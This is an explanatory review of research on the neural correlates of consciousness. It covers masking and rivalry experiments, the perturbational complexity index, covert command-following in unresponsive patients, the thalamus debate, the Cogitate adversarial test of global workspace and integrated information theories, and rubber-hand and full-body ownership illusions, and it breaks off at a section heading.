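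Masking hides an image by showing another pattern, the mask, straight after it. If the mask follows quickly enough, people say they didn't see the image. In a study of ten patients, the occipital and temporal lobes (the back and sides of the brain) responded early to written words whether or not a mask hid them. From about 200 milliseconds after a word appeared, the response was stronger for words that weren't hidden. But researchers have to change the mask's timing or duration to make a word visible, so the two sets of trials also differ in what is on the screen. Many laboratories now prefer faint images for this reason.

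Binocular rivalry lets researchers study changes in conscious perception while the images stay the same. They show a different image to each eye, such as a face to the left and a house to the right. People see the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again. Zaretskaya and Narinyan (2014), in *Introspection, attention or awareness?*, note that the switches are vivid and look much like a real change of image.

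*A new no-report paradigm* describes recordings from two face-selective areas in macaques during rivalry between a face and an object. A large proportion of the neurons in one area, and most in the other, followed what the monkey saw. Some of the activity also represented the hidden image, so activity for a face in these areas doesn't prove that the monkey sees one.

In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described blindsight in a man known as D.B., who had lost part of his primary visual cortex, where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. He said he saw nothing in the affected part of his visual field, but when asked to guess, he pointed to flashes of light there and distinguished lines at different angles far better than chance. People can evidently use visual information that they deny seeing, so a response to an image is not enough to show that someone experienced it.

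Some researchers think people with blindsight do have faint visual experiences but don't call them seeing. The same doubt applies to healthy volunteers. Stockart and colleagues point out that how readily a person says "I saw it" affects which trials count as conscious, whatever the person experienced.

### How reporting gets in the way

Suppose a woman presses a button whenever she sees a faint face. On those trials her brain also decides that a face was there, keeps it in memory and prepares a finger movement. This activity accompanies seeing the face, but none of it has to be part of the experience. Other differences between trials arise before the face appears. She may see it on some trials because she was already more alert or attending to the right place.

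Rivalry experiments have this problem too. According to *Perceptual Rivalry*, attending to one of the images keeps it visible longer, and attention alone can activate the neurons that process that image.

Early brain scans of people reporting binocular rivalry showed activity in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, and many researchers concluded that these regions were essential to experience. *The No-Report Paradigm* describes how Frässle and colleagues tested this conclusion in 2014. They showed each person two patterns moving in opposite directions, one to each eye. The eyes reflexively follow a moving pattern slowly and then jump back, so the direction of the slow movement reveals which pattern the person sees. They first checked that these eye movements matched what people reported, then compared people who reported each switch between patterns with people who only watched.

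When people reported what they saw, rivalry produced more frontal activity than a replay in which the images actually changed. When they only watched, most of that frontal difference disappeared, while differences in the occipital and parietal lobes remained. Much of the frontal signal in the earlier scans therefore came from reporting the switches or thinking about them.

The eye-movement method works only with some patterns. *Optokinetic nystagmus reflects perceptual directions in the onset binocular rivalry* reports that when one eye is shown a pattern moving horizontally and the other a pattern moving vertically, the eyes move in the average of the two directions, but people see only one of them. Patterns moving in opposite directions, which Frässle and colleagues used, don't cause this mismatch.

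The dispute continued partly because brain scans can't detect single neurons and so can miss activity. *What's up with Prefrontal Cortex?* cites a 2012 study in which the activity of single prefrontal neurons tracked the visible image while a flash to the other eye hid a competing one. Stockart and colleagues add that electrodes in animals have detected clear prefrontal activity even when the animals did not report what they saw, activity that scans and scalp electrodes had not readily found.

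Removing the report also doesn't stop people from thinking. Someone watching passively may still silently notice each switch, which could produce frontal activity that has nothing to do with seeing. People may also pay less attention when they have no task and so see fewer of the stimuli, which could make frontal activity disappear even if it is related to seeing.

In a study of 29 patients, Stockart's team trained a program to detect from brain activity whether a patient had just reported seeing a faint face. They then showed the patients faces at two strengths without asking for a report. The same program could distinguish the stronger faces from the weaker ones using activity in the visual cortex on the underside of the brain, but not using activity in the parietal or frontal cortex. This suggests that the visual signal is more than a by-product of reporting. The team warns that the result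 doesn't rule out the parietal and frontal cortex, because the electrodes averaged over large groups of neurons. In a separate study of one patient, individual parietal neurons tracked the strength of a touch that the patient didn't have to report.

### Front or back of the cortex

Theories of consciousness differ on whether a visual experience requires activity in the prefrontal cortex or whether activity further back in the brain is enough, and the question is still open. Both kinds of theory predict a neural correlate at the back, so finding one there can't decide between them. To support the theories that don't require the prefrontal cortex, experiments also have to show that no activity further forward is needed.

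One test is how long the activity lasts. In a study of ten patients who looked at clear pictures of faces and houses, researchers could tell what was on the screen from activity at the back of the brain for as long as the picture stayed up. They could tell from frontal and parietal activity only briefly after the picture appeared. Stockart and colleagues suggest that experiences are encoded mainly at the back, while the front may help select what enters them. A brief signal that selects an experience might still be necessary for having it.

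The test also assumes that people keep experiencing a picture for as long as they look at it. Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts argue in *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (The Transmitter, 2026) that consciousness science has reached an impasse because researchers wrongly assume that waking experience is continuous. If they are right, the brevity of frontal activity is weaker evidence than it seems against the front of the brain having a role in consciousness.

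Only a few studies have used electrodes inside the human brain to compare responses to seen and unseen stimuli without asking participants to report what they saw. Such studies provide the most direct evidence on the neural correlates of consciousness, and researchers have barely begun to collect it. Thirty years without agreement is therefore a poor basis for calling the problem intractable or predicting that it will take centuries to solve.

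### Early or late, cause or consequence

Researchers also disagree about when an experience begins. *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* describes two candidate signals that scalp electrodes can detect. The visual awareness negativity appears at the back of the head about 200 milliseconds after an image. The P3b comes later and spreads more widely, and supporters of global neuronal workspace theory take it as a sign that the brain is broadcasting the content.

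The P3b is now a less convincing marker of experience, since it doesn't appear when researchers account for the activity involved in making a decision. The earlier signal could reflect attention, so it isn't established as the correlate either. In recordings from electrodes inside the brain, differences between seen and unseen stimuli begin anywhere from under 100 to over 300 milliseconds in the visual cortex beyond its primary area, and from 200 to over 500 milliseconds in the prefrontal and parietal cortex. The timing varies with the task and with which neurons the electrodes pick up, so Stockart and colleagues doubt that exact timings will help much in choosing between theories.

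Timing also does not show whether activity is part of an experience, a condition for it or one of its effects. A study of six patients tried to separate the first two. The researchers made pictures easier to see, either by making them clearer or by showing the patients a clear version beforehand. Both methods made patients report seeing the pictures more often. If activity in the visual cortex were the experience itself, both should have changed it. Of the seven recording sites that responded more strongly to one category of picture, six were affected by the pictures' clarity, but none was affected by the earlier viewing.

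The researchers concluded that this activity is not the correlate. But having seen a picture before may make people more willing to say they see it, without changing their experience. If so, the activity could still be the correlate.

In binocular rivalry, neurons in the medial temporal lobe began to favour the upcoming image more than a second before patients reported the switch. The activity of some frontal neurons predicted the switch even earlier. These neurons may help settle the competition between the images, which would make their activity a cause of the new experience rather than part of it.

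Stimulating the brain is a stronger test of cause than recording from it. When doctors pass a weak current between electrodes before epilepsy surgery, patients often report flashes, sounds or tingling. This shows that activity at the stimulated site can cause an experience. But the current also sends signals along nerve fibres to other regions, so the experience may depend on activity elsewhere.

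### Being conscious at all

The experiments above concern the contents of consciousness, such as seeing a face. Researchers also want to know what distinguishes a brain that is conscious of anything from one in a coma or under anaesthesia. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) measures how complex the brain's response is to a magnetic pulse. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes the calculation:

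1. A coil against the head sends a magnetic pulse into a patch of cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record the response for 300 milliseconds.
2. Software estimates where in the cortex the signals came from. It then fills in a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment, putting a 1 where the pulse caused a statistically reliable response and a 0 everywhere else.
3. An algorithm measures how far the table can be compressed.

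The algorithm, called Lempel-Ziv, reads the digits in order and divides them into pieces. It extends each piece as long as it could copy the digits from earlier in the sequence, and ends the piece at the first digit that breaks the match. The sequence 0101010101010101 divides into three pieces: 0, 1 and the repeating remainder. The sequence 0001101001000101 is just as long but divides into six: 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101.

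If a table has *L* digits and needs *c* pieces, and a share *p* of its digits are 1s, the index is:

PCI = c × log₂(L) / (L × H),  where H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The division corrects for the table's size and the number of 1s in it. A very large table of random digits would score close to 1.

A response that stays near the pulse gives a low score. So does one that spreads everywhere as the same slow wave, because the rows repeat one another. The score is high only when distant regions respond to the pulse in different ways. The statistical test in the second step removes most electrical noise, so noise alone doesn't produce a high score.

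Researchers set a cutoff for the index using people whose state of consciousness was already known, then tried it on patients with brain injuries. Patients in a vegetative state, who wake and sleep but show no sign of awareness, typically score 0.19 to 0.31. Minimally conscious patients, who show limited signs such as following an object with their eyes, typically score 0.32 to 0.49. *Revolutionizing treatment for disorders of consciousness* cites a study of 38 minimally conscious and 43 vegetative patients in which the index detected 94% of the minimally conscious ones.

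*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* reports an independent check of the index on 24 patients. Eleven of the 12 minimally conscious patients (92%) scored above the cutoff, as did four of the 11 in a vegetative state. These four might have been conscious but unable to show it, or the index might have been wrong. We can't tell which from the validation figures, because they measure agreement with what doctors observe at the bedside, and these four patients showed no signs of consciousness there.

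### Patients who follow commands without moving

One way to test whether unresponsive patients are conscious is to ask them to imagine doing something. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* recounts the first well-known case, from 2006. Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman five months after a severe injury had left her in a vegetative state. They asked her to imagine playing tennis, then walking through her home. Each request produced brain activity much like that of healthy volunteers.

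Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, asked 353 adults at six centres to perform tasks such as imagining opening and closing a hand, and checked for responses in their brain activity using brain scans, scalp electrodes or both. Of the 241 patients who gave no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) showed a response on these tests.

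Some of the 241 patients could follow things with their eyes, an outward sign of consciousness, and they made up 53% of the 60 who responded. The study's rounded percentages imply that about 28 of the roughly 140 patients with no outward sign of consciousness, or one in five, followed commands in their brain activity.

A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Another 112 patients could follow commands at the bedside, but the tests detected a response in only 38% of them. The tasks require several minutes of attention and memory, and the analysis is strict to avoid false positives. If the tests missed the same share of able patients in both groups, about 65% of the outwardly unresponsive patients could follow commands. Nobody knows whether that assumption is true, so the figure only illustrates how many patients the tests could be missing.

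Even the 25% may not apply to other groups of patients. Bodien and colleagues didn't sample patients randomly, and those with long-standing injuries had all survived long enough to reach a specialised centre. The rate ranged from 2% to 45% across centres, which recruited and tested patients differently. Results from scans and scalp electrodes also agreed little more often than expected by chance.

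Doctors can therefore find some conscious patients whom they would otherwise miss, without knowing what makes those patients conscious. But the patient has to understand and follow an instruction, so one who feels pain but can't understand speech would fail the test.

### Cortex or thalamus

The thalamus, deep in the brain, relays most signals from the senses to the cortex. It helps control whether a person is awake, but neuroscientists disagree about whether it also has a direct role in particular experiences.

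Neuroscience News' *Key Brain Gateway to Conscious Perception Identified* reports that, in a 2025 study in *Science*, Zepeng Fang and colleagues recorded from both the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex in five patients with chronic headaches that drugs hadn't relieved. The patients looked for faint striped patterns and answered by moving their eyes. The team matched the eye movements for seen and unseen patterns, so the movements couldn't easily explain a difference in brain activity.

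Activity in two groups of cells in the thalamus, the intralaminar and medial nuclei, differed between seen and unseen patterns earlier and more strongly than activity in the prefrontal cortex did. The difference in the thalamus began as early as 200 milliseconds after a pattern appeared. Slow rhythms in these nuclei also drove activity in the prefrontal cortex, so the researchers proposed that the nuclei act as a gate for conscious perception.

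Other studies support a role for the thalamus. *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* describes a thalamic signal in seven patients that appeared when they reported seeing a face. *Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings* describes thalamic neurons that responded differently to touches people felt and touches they missed. In *Role of thalamus in human conscious perception*, a 2025 experiment, ultrasound aimed at one part of the thalamus made healthy people better at recognising faint objects. This is evidence that the thalamus has a causal role in perception, though it doesn't show that the experience takes place there.

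Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural mechanism of conscious perception for potential clinical applications*, claim that Fang's study overturned the traditional view of the cortex as the centre of conscious perception. Four of the letter's seven authors also worked on that study. The study's results don't support such a strong claim. The team compared the thalamus with the prefrontal cortex, not with the visual cortex, where other studies have found differences from about 150 milliseconds. PsyPost's *neuroscientists identify key gatekeeper of human consciousness* adds that medical need determined where the electrodes went, so the study could have missed important regions. Fang and colleagues themselves suggest that the cortex supplies much of an experience's content.

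The thalamus might also only prepare the brain to perceive. In *Rhythmic interactions between the mediodorsal thalamus and prefrontal cortex*, a study of six patients, the timing of thalamic rhythms predicted how well people would detect an upcoming image. Fang's study is a good reason to include the thalamus in theories of consciousness, but not to remove the cortex from them. Fang's study also matters for emulation, because a model of the cortex alone, like the mouse model on the Fugaku supercomputer, could lack something consciousness requires.

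Work reported in 2026 has drawn more attention to deep brain structures. The Brighter Side's *Researchers may have discovered the key to understanding human consciousness* describes recordings from the thalamus in 17 people with epilepsy. Fourteen of them had a fast rhythm, between 19 and 45 cycles a second, that was present when they were awake or in REM sleep, when vivid dreams are common, and disappeared in non-REM sleep. Mail.ru's *А вдруг это душа?* points out that it is still unknown whether the rhythm helps to produce consciousness or only accompanies it.

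Marshall Devor and Mark Baron look deeper still, to the brainstem. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, reports their argument that it is the source of raw consciousness. Their main evidence is that stimulating the cortex can make people see light or hear sounds but almost never causes pain. Even in the insula, a buried part of the cortex where stimulation sometimes does hurt, only 8 of 313 sites produced pain in one study, according to Ralls, in *Where does consciousness begin?*

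Devor's team also made 828 tiny injections of anaesthetic into the brains of 182 rats. The rats lost consciousness only when the drug reached one small region of the brainstem. This shows that the region can switch consciousness off, but not that it produces experience. When the researchers destroyed only that region, the rats did not fall into a coma.

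## Experiments that set theories of consciousness against each other

A theory of consciousness has to identify the neural correlates of consciousness and explain why that activity matters when other activity doesn't. The philosopher Tim Bayne writes in PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* that in 2022 he and the neuroscientist Anil Seth listed 22 theories based on the biology of the brain. A broader count in 2024 found more than 200.

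The four families of theory that get most of the attention are global workspace, integrated information, higher-order and recurrent-processing theories. A large experiment has now tested the first two against each other, under rules that supporters of both accepted beforehand.

### Global neuronal workspace theory

On this theory, specialised circuits do most of the brain's work unconsciously and in parallel. A picture of a face becomes conscious in four steps:

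1. The visual cortex processes the picture. The person isn't yet conscious of it.
2. If the signal is strong enough and the person is paying attention, it reaches the workspace, a network of neurons with long fibres that link the prefrontal cortex to parietal and higher sensory areas.
3. These neurons excite one another, and their activity suddenly surges. Theorists call this ignition and expect it 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appears.
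4. The network broadcasts the content to systems for memory, speech and planning. Being conscious of the face consists in this wide availability.

A weaker signal fades without igniting the network. Stanislas Dehaene, who developed the theory with colleagues, presents ignition as one of its key predictions in his 2026 Collège de France lecture, *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*. The workspace must also update when an experience changes, so a second ignition should follow when the picture disappears. Between the two ignitions, the brain can hold the content in a silent form.

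### Integrated information theory

Giulio Tononi, who developed integrated information theory, starts from experience. A person sees one scene, not a left half and a separate right half. He infers that whatever physically underlies an experience must also be unified, with parts that affect one another so much that something would be lost if they were separated. The theory's measure of this unity is called phi.

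Two pairs of switches illustrate the idea. Each switch starts on or off at random. In the separate pair, each switch keeps its own setting at every step. In the linked pair, each switch takes the other's setting. Let *I* be the information that present settings give about the next ones, in bits, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. A simple measure of integration is:

integration = I(both switches) − [I(A alone) + I(B alone)]

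| Pair | I(both) | I(A alone) | I(B alone) | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Linked | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

In either pair, anyone who knows both current settings can predict both next settings. But in the linked pair, A's next setting can't be predicted from A's current setting alone, because it depends on B. The linked pair as a whole therefore carries information that its parts lack. The current version of the theory uses a more complicated measure that also covers the causes of a system's present state.

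Phi depends on the division that disrupts the system least. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide *n* parts into two groups. Two switches allow one division, but the worm's 302 neurons allow about 4 × 10⁹⁰, so nobody can calculate phi for a real brain by checking every division. Experiments instead test a further claim that in humans the system with the most phi probably lies mainly in the back of the cortex, where the wiring seems well suited to high phi.

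### Higher-order and recurrent-processing theories

Higher-order theories hold that to see a face consciously, the brain must represent both the face and itself as seeing it. Many versions place this second representation in the prefrontal cortex, but they differ on whether the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of the experience or only makes content from further back in the brain conscious. According to Victor Lamme's recurrent-processing theory, signals first sweep forward through the visual areas without producing experience. Experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones, and this doesn't require a broadcast to the front of the brain.

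### A test that both sides helped to design

For years, supporters of each theory mostly ran their own experiments. Mudrik (2025) and her co-authors cite a 2022 analysis that could predict from a study's methods alone which theory it would support.

An adversarial collaboration is meant to prevent this. Rival theorists agree on an experiment for which their theories make different predictions, and write down beforehand what would count as a pass or a failure. Researchers committed to neither theory then collect and analyse the data. According to The New York Times (2025), Lucia Melloni and like-minded scientists began planning such a test of the workspace and integrated information theories in 2018. They called themselves the Cogitate Consortium and published the results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*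 (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025).

The study had 256 participants. The consortium scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, which locates brain activity well but tracks it slowly. It recorded another 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields and tracks activity quickly but locates it less well. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their heads.

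All participants watched a stream of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and looked for particular targets. When the targets were one face and one object, the letters and shapes didn't matter to the task, so activity they produced was less likely to come from deciding or reporting. For the scans and MEG, the consortium tuned its analysis on a third of the data and ran the test on the rest.

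The study tested whether the activity that each theory requires was present when people were clearly having an experience. All the pictures were easy to see, so it didn't compare seen with unseen images, as most experiments on neural correlates do. This kind of test can provide evidence against a theory, but it can't identify the neural correlate of consciousness.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Result | Workspace theory | Result |
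|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which areas carry the content? | The back of the cortex; the front adds nothing | Supported | The prefrontal cortex as well | Partly supported |
| What happens while a picture stays on? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Passed, with a gap | Prefrontal bursts when it appears and disappears | First burst only |
| Which areas synchronise? | Face or object areas with early visual areas, throughout | Failed | Face or object areas with the prefrontal cortex, briefly | Failed on the agreed measure |

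### What each prediction met

To test the first prediction, the consortium trained programs to tell from brain activity what a person was looking at. Using electrodes at the back of the brain, a program could distinguish faces from objects with over 95% accuracy for roughly as long as the picture was shown. Using prefrontal electrodes, it reached about 70% accuracy (guessing would give 50%), and only for a few tenths of a second.

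Finer details were a bigger problem for workspace theory. Activity at the back of the brain revealed whether a face was turned left, right or to the front, again with about 95% accuracy in the electrode data. Prefrontal electrodes and scans did not reveal it. Accuracy with prefrontal MEG was 35%, against a chance level of 33%, and even that signal might have come from further back. The consortium found no trace in the prefrontal cortex of which particular face or object it was. Participants clearly saw these details, so a workspace that broadcasts every conscious content should have held them.

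The test of the second prediction produced the most awkward result for workspace theory. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted bursts of activity at both the start and the end of the picture's display. The same analysis found that pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it. A looser, exploratory search found one prefrontal electrode with both bursts, but they came earlier than the theory predicts.

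Integrated information theory met the agreed criteria here, though on thin evidence. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was on the screen, and among the 53 that responded more strongly to faces, only 8 did. Information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, although the face was still on the screen.

Both theories failed the third prediction. To measure synchrony, the consortium compared the rhythms of two areas and noted how far one lagged behind the other on each trial. If θⱼ is the lag on trial *j*, written as an angle, the measure is:

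synchrony = average of cos(θⱼ − θₖ) over all pairs of trials j and k

If the lag is the same on every trial, each cosine is 1 and so is the average. Random lags give an average near 0. The consortium compared this average between face and object trials, for example, to test whether an area that responds more strongly to faces synchronised more when a face was shown.

Integrated information theory predicted synchrony between such areas and early visual cortex throughout the experience. The observed synchrony ended in less than 0.75 seconds, involved only slow rhythms and mostly reflected the brain's immediate reaction to the picture. Workspace theory predicted brief synchrony with the prefrontal cortex, but the electrodes detected none in the predicted period. A second measure, based on the strength of the rhythms, did show a prefrontal link in that period. The consortium added this measure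 only after the first had failed, so the result is worth following up but does not count as a passed test.

### How the two sides replied

The consortium declined to name a winner. Rony Hirschhorn, one of its members, told Middlebrooks (2025) that "both theories have some homework to do".

Boly, Koch and Tononi accepted on behalf of integrated information theory that the data didn't support the synchrony prediction, but they doubted that the data could have supported it. They objected that only 12 electrodes were in early visual cortex, against 472 in the prefrontal cortex. This is a fair complaint, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge it. They also objected that the consortium had relaxed a rule about which electrodes to include, but this carries less weight because the stricter rule gave similar results. Finally, they suggested that the relevant synchrony might occur in slower rhythms,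 which amounts to a new prediction that needs its own test.

In their published reply, *GNW theoretical framework*, defenders of workspace theory cite in its support the burst of activity after a picture appears, which occurred even when the picture was irrelevant to the task. They also object that an experiment using only visible pictures can't test the theory's central claim, about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. That limits how far the study could support the theory, but it does little to excuse the missing second burst, which the theory's proponents had predicted for visible pictures.

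Dehaene blamed the adverse results on where the electrodes were and how coarse their signals are. He also questioned whether people experience a picture the whole time it is on screen. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the strong responses when pictures appeared. Fallon and Pitts, both members of the consortium, give the second some support by denying in The Transmitter that experience is continuous. But even someone whose experience of a face had lapsed would probably notice the face vanish, and according to workspace theory, noticing that requires an ignition.

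### Core claims and added assumptions

Neither failure refutes the central idea of either theory. Ferrante and colleagues tested where and when each theory expects the relevant activity, because nobody yet knows how to test phi or the workspace directly. Tononi could keep phi and drop the link between integration and steady synchrony, and Dehaene could keep the broadcast but place part of it outside the prefrontal cortex.

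In *No Support Beyond Reach*, Chis-Ciure (2026) warns that theorists who make such choices after seeing the data credit a success to the whole theory and blame a failure on an electrode or a frequency band. He finds both habits in the comments of Dehaene, who holds that the experiment could not test phi but treats the first prefrontal burst as confirming workspace theory.

Basic probability implies that a result can support a theory's core only if the opposite result would have counted against it. Suppose a burst has an 80% chance under one theory and a 40% chance under its rival. Seeing the burst doubles the odds in the first theory's favour. The chance of no burst is 20% under the first theory and 60% under the rival, so seeing no burst cuts those odds to a third of their original value.

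A defender can answer that it is often rational to suspect the equipment first. Chis-Ciure accepts this, and asks only that theorists record beforehand which part of the theory each outcome would count for or against. The Cogitate documents didn't do this, and they were inconsistent about whether the predicted synchrony had to be in fast rhythms, so the two sides can still argue about whether slow rhythms would have counted.

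The results that favor integrated information theory don't support phi, its measure of integrated information, because recurrent-processing theory also predicts visual content at the back of the brain and doesn't use phi. The weak prefrontal results also count against higher-order theories in which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of experience.

Better theories alone may not be enough, because the instruments are crude. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a paper from October 2026, argues that the study's larger lesson is about measurement. Seth also told SciTechDaily, in *Epic Brain Showdown Reveals Surprising Origins of Human Consciousness*, that one experiment can't settle the matter because the theories differ too much in what they try to explain and the methods are too coarse.

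### The charge of pseudoscience

The consortium announced its first results in June 2023, and some press coverage treated integrated information theory as the front-runner. *The Consciousness of Neuroscience*, a commentary from that November, said that if the theory hadn't won, "its contender certainly did worse".

In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They argued that the experiment had tested side predictions with little logical connection to the theory's core. They said the theory should be labeled pseudoscience until it was testable as a whole. They also worried about the theory's influence on decisions about coma patients and other ethical questions.

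The dispute moved to *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. The critics, writing as IIT-Concerned, argued that the quantities researchers measure in studies of integrated information theory (IIT) aren't phi, so the theory's core claims remain unestablished. For example, IIT helped inspire the perturbational complexity index, but a theorist who rejects phi can use the index just as well. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the critics were judging IIT, which starts from experience, by the standards of a paradigm that explains consciousness by what the brain computes. A third commentary, by Alex Gomez-Marin and Seth, urged the field to move beyond such accusations.

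The critics are right that nobody has tested the core of the theory, but "pseudoscience" is the wrong word for it. Its proponents committed in writing to a prediction that could fail, let other people test it, and acknowledged that the results didn't support it. Nobody has directly tested the core of workspace theory either, and the signatories didn't call that theory pseudoscience.

### Other collaborations

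A second group, INTREPID, is comparing integrated information theory with two other theories, which Corcoran et al. (2025) describe together. In neurorepresentationalism, experience is the brain's best guess about the body and its surroundings, built from all the senses. In active inference, the brain constantly predicts its inputs and acts to improve its predictions.

In December 2025, INTREPID published a test of the active inference account, *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*. The paper explains that each experiment in the project bears most directly on one theory, and that the other theories may need extra assumptions to yield a prediction. If a prediction that relies on those assumptions turns out wrong, it may therefore count for little against the theory.

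Another INTREPID experiment tests a more distinctive prediction of integrated information theory. Each eye has a blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves and there are no light receptors. The theory predicts that space around it looks slightly warped because the brain's connections differ there, even if the neurons concerned are not firing. The team set out its plan in January 2026 in *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*. A clear failure would be harder to blame on a missing brain rhythm, since the prediction doesn't depend on one.

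Koch, Tononi and the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache have also joined a collaboration that will test their two theories in monkeys and mice. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan. Animal experiments can record many single neurons, which the Cogitate study couldn't do. The Cogitate consortium designed two experiments, and the *Nature* results come from the first. It has released its MEG recordings, described in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*, so other researchers can check its analysis or try their own.

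Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen argued in *Neuron* in October 2026 that grand theories of consciousness have not been worth the effort, according to *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026). Owen's tennis experiment with an unresponsive patient helps their case, because it required no theory of why brains are conscious. But the experiment relied on instructions, and researchers need something closer to a theory to find out whether a newborn or an octopus, which can't follow instructions, is conscious.

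### A bet lost after 25 years

In 1998 Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear neural correlate of consciousness within 25 years. Koch conceded in June 2023, at the New York meeting where the consortium presented its first results. Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness* reports that those results supported his concession. He then offered the same bet for another 25 years, and Chalmers accepted.

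Koch knew the field as well as anyone and was still too optimistic, so short forecasts from enthusiasts deserve some suspicion. His loss is much weaker evidence about long forecasts. For most of those 25 years, rival theorists had no agreed way to test their ideas against each other. Their first big attempt took about seven years from planning to publication and gave both sides results they hadn't wanted. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, describe the biological basis of consciousness as "a substantial challenge for 21st-century science", without predicting that it will be solved by 2048 or that it will take centuries. Koch could also win the second bet without anyone solving the hard problem, because the bet only requires finding a correlate of consciousness.

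## Whether the self has a location in the brain

Koch's bet concerns experiences such as seeing a face. People also feel that someone is having those experiences, and neuroscientists have searched the brain for the source of that feeling. They haven't found one place that produces it. A sceptic might take this as a sign of how little science knows about the mind. Another explanation is that "the self" is a name for several different things:

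- body ownership, the feeling that a hand or a body is one's own
- self-location, the feeling of being in a particular place and seeing the world from there
- agency, the feeling of being the one who causes an action
- a life story, made up of memories and beliefs about what kind of person one is

Brain damage can affect one of these without the others. *Exploring Self-Consciousness From Self- and Other-Image Recognition in the Mirror* describes stroke patients who are convinced that a paralysed arm or leg is moving properly, so their sense of agency is badly wrong. Some patients feel that the limb isn't theirs and may say it belongs to someone else, which is a failure of ownership. *Tool-use* lists injuries that have led people to disown a limb, including damage to the thalamus, the amygdala, parts of the frontal lobe and the area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, so even the sense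 of ownership doesn't seem to depend on a single place in the brain.

### Illusions of owning another body

Botvinick and Cohen (1998), in *Rubber hands ‘feel’ touch that eyes see*, described a way to change the feeling of owning a hand in healthy people. A person's real hand is hidden behind a screen, and a rubber hand is placed in view. An experimenter brushes both hands at the same time and in matching places. After a while, many people say they feel the touch on the rubber hand and that it seems to be their own. Researchers measure the illusion with a questionnaire and by asking people to show, without looking, where their hidden hand is, which they tend to place too close to the rubber hand. As a comparison, the experimenter brushes the two hands out of time, which usually weakens the illusion.

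In 2007 two teams extended the method to the whole body. Bigna Lenggenhager and colleagues filmed people from behind and showed them the video in a headset, so that they saw their own backs a couple of metres in front of them. When an experimenter stroked their backs and the stroking they saw matched the stroking they felt, people tended to identify with the body in front of them. The team then moved them backwards, without letting them see, and asked them to return to where they had stood. People went too far forward, towards where they had seen the body.

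Henrik Ehrsson also gave people a view of themselves from behind, but he touched their real chests with one rod, out of sight, while moving a second rod towards a point just below the cameras. His participants felt that they were sitting behind their own bodies. When he swung a hammer at that point, they sweated more after matched touches than after mismatched ones. People's felt location shifted forward in one experiment and backward in the other, depending on where the touch seemed to land.

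Expectations can easily affect questionnaire answers and walking tests, so Aspell, Lenggenhager and Blanke (2009), in *Keeping in Touch with One's Self*, added a timed task. They attached four small vibrators to people's backs, each paired with a light. Participants watched their own backs in a headset and quickly said whether a vibration was high or low while ignoring the lights. The vibrations seemed to them closer to the body in the headset than they really were.

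### How much of the illusion is suggestion

People vary widely in how readily they respond to suggestion under hypnosis. In *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia*, Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020) measured this suggestibility in 353 people and tested them on the rubber hand illusion. More suggestible people reported stronger effects, and the relationship was about as strong as the one between overall suggestibility and a single item on a hypnosis test. Lush and colleagues argued that people may unintentionally produce the experience themselves because they can tell what the experimenter expects.

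Ehrsson and colleagues reanalysed the data in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*. Every participant had done the test with both matched and mismatched stroking. Because a suggestible person might give high ratings both times, the difference between the two ratings is the better measure of the illusion. Lush's team had told a third of the participants that matched strokes would work better and another third that mismatched strokes would. In the remaining third, who received no instructions, suggestibility didn't predict the difference in ratings.

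Lush and Seth (2022), in *Reply to*, argued that expectation drives at least part of what people report. They have a point, since anyone can guess that matched strokes are meant to produce the illusion, so mismatched strokes are a poor control for expectation. *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion* argues the opposite. Lush's participants averaged only 1.6 on a suggestibility scale from 0 to 5, so few were likely to hallucinate a touch vividly.

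The dispute is still open. A correlation across people can't settle it, because it doesn't show how much of the average person's illusion comes from suggestion. On either account, the feeling of owning a body depends on information that an experimenter can change within minutes, but the illusions don't show where the brain combines that information.

### Electrodes that move the self

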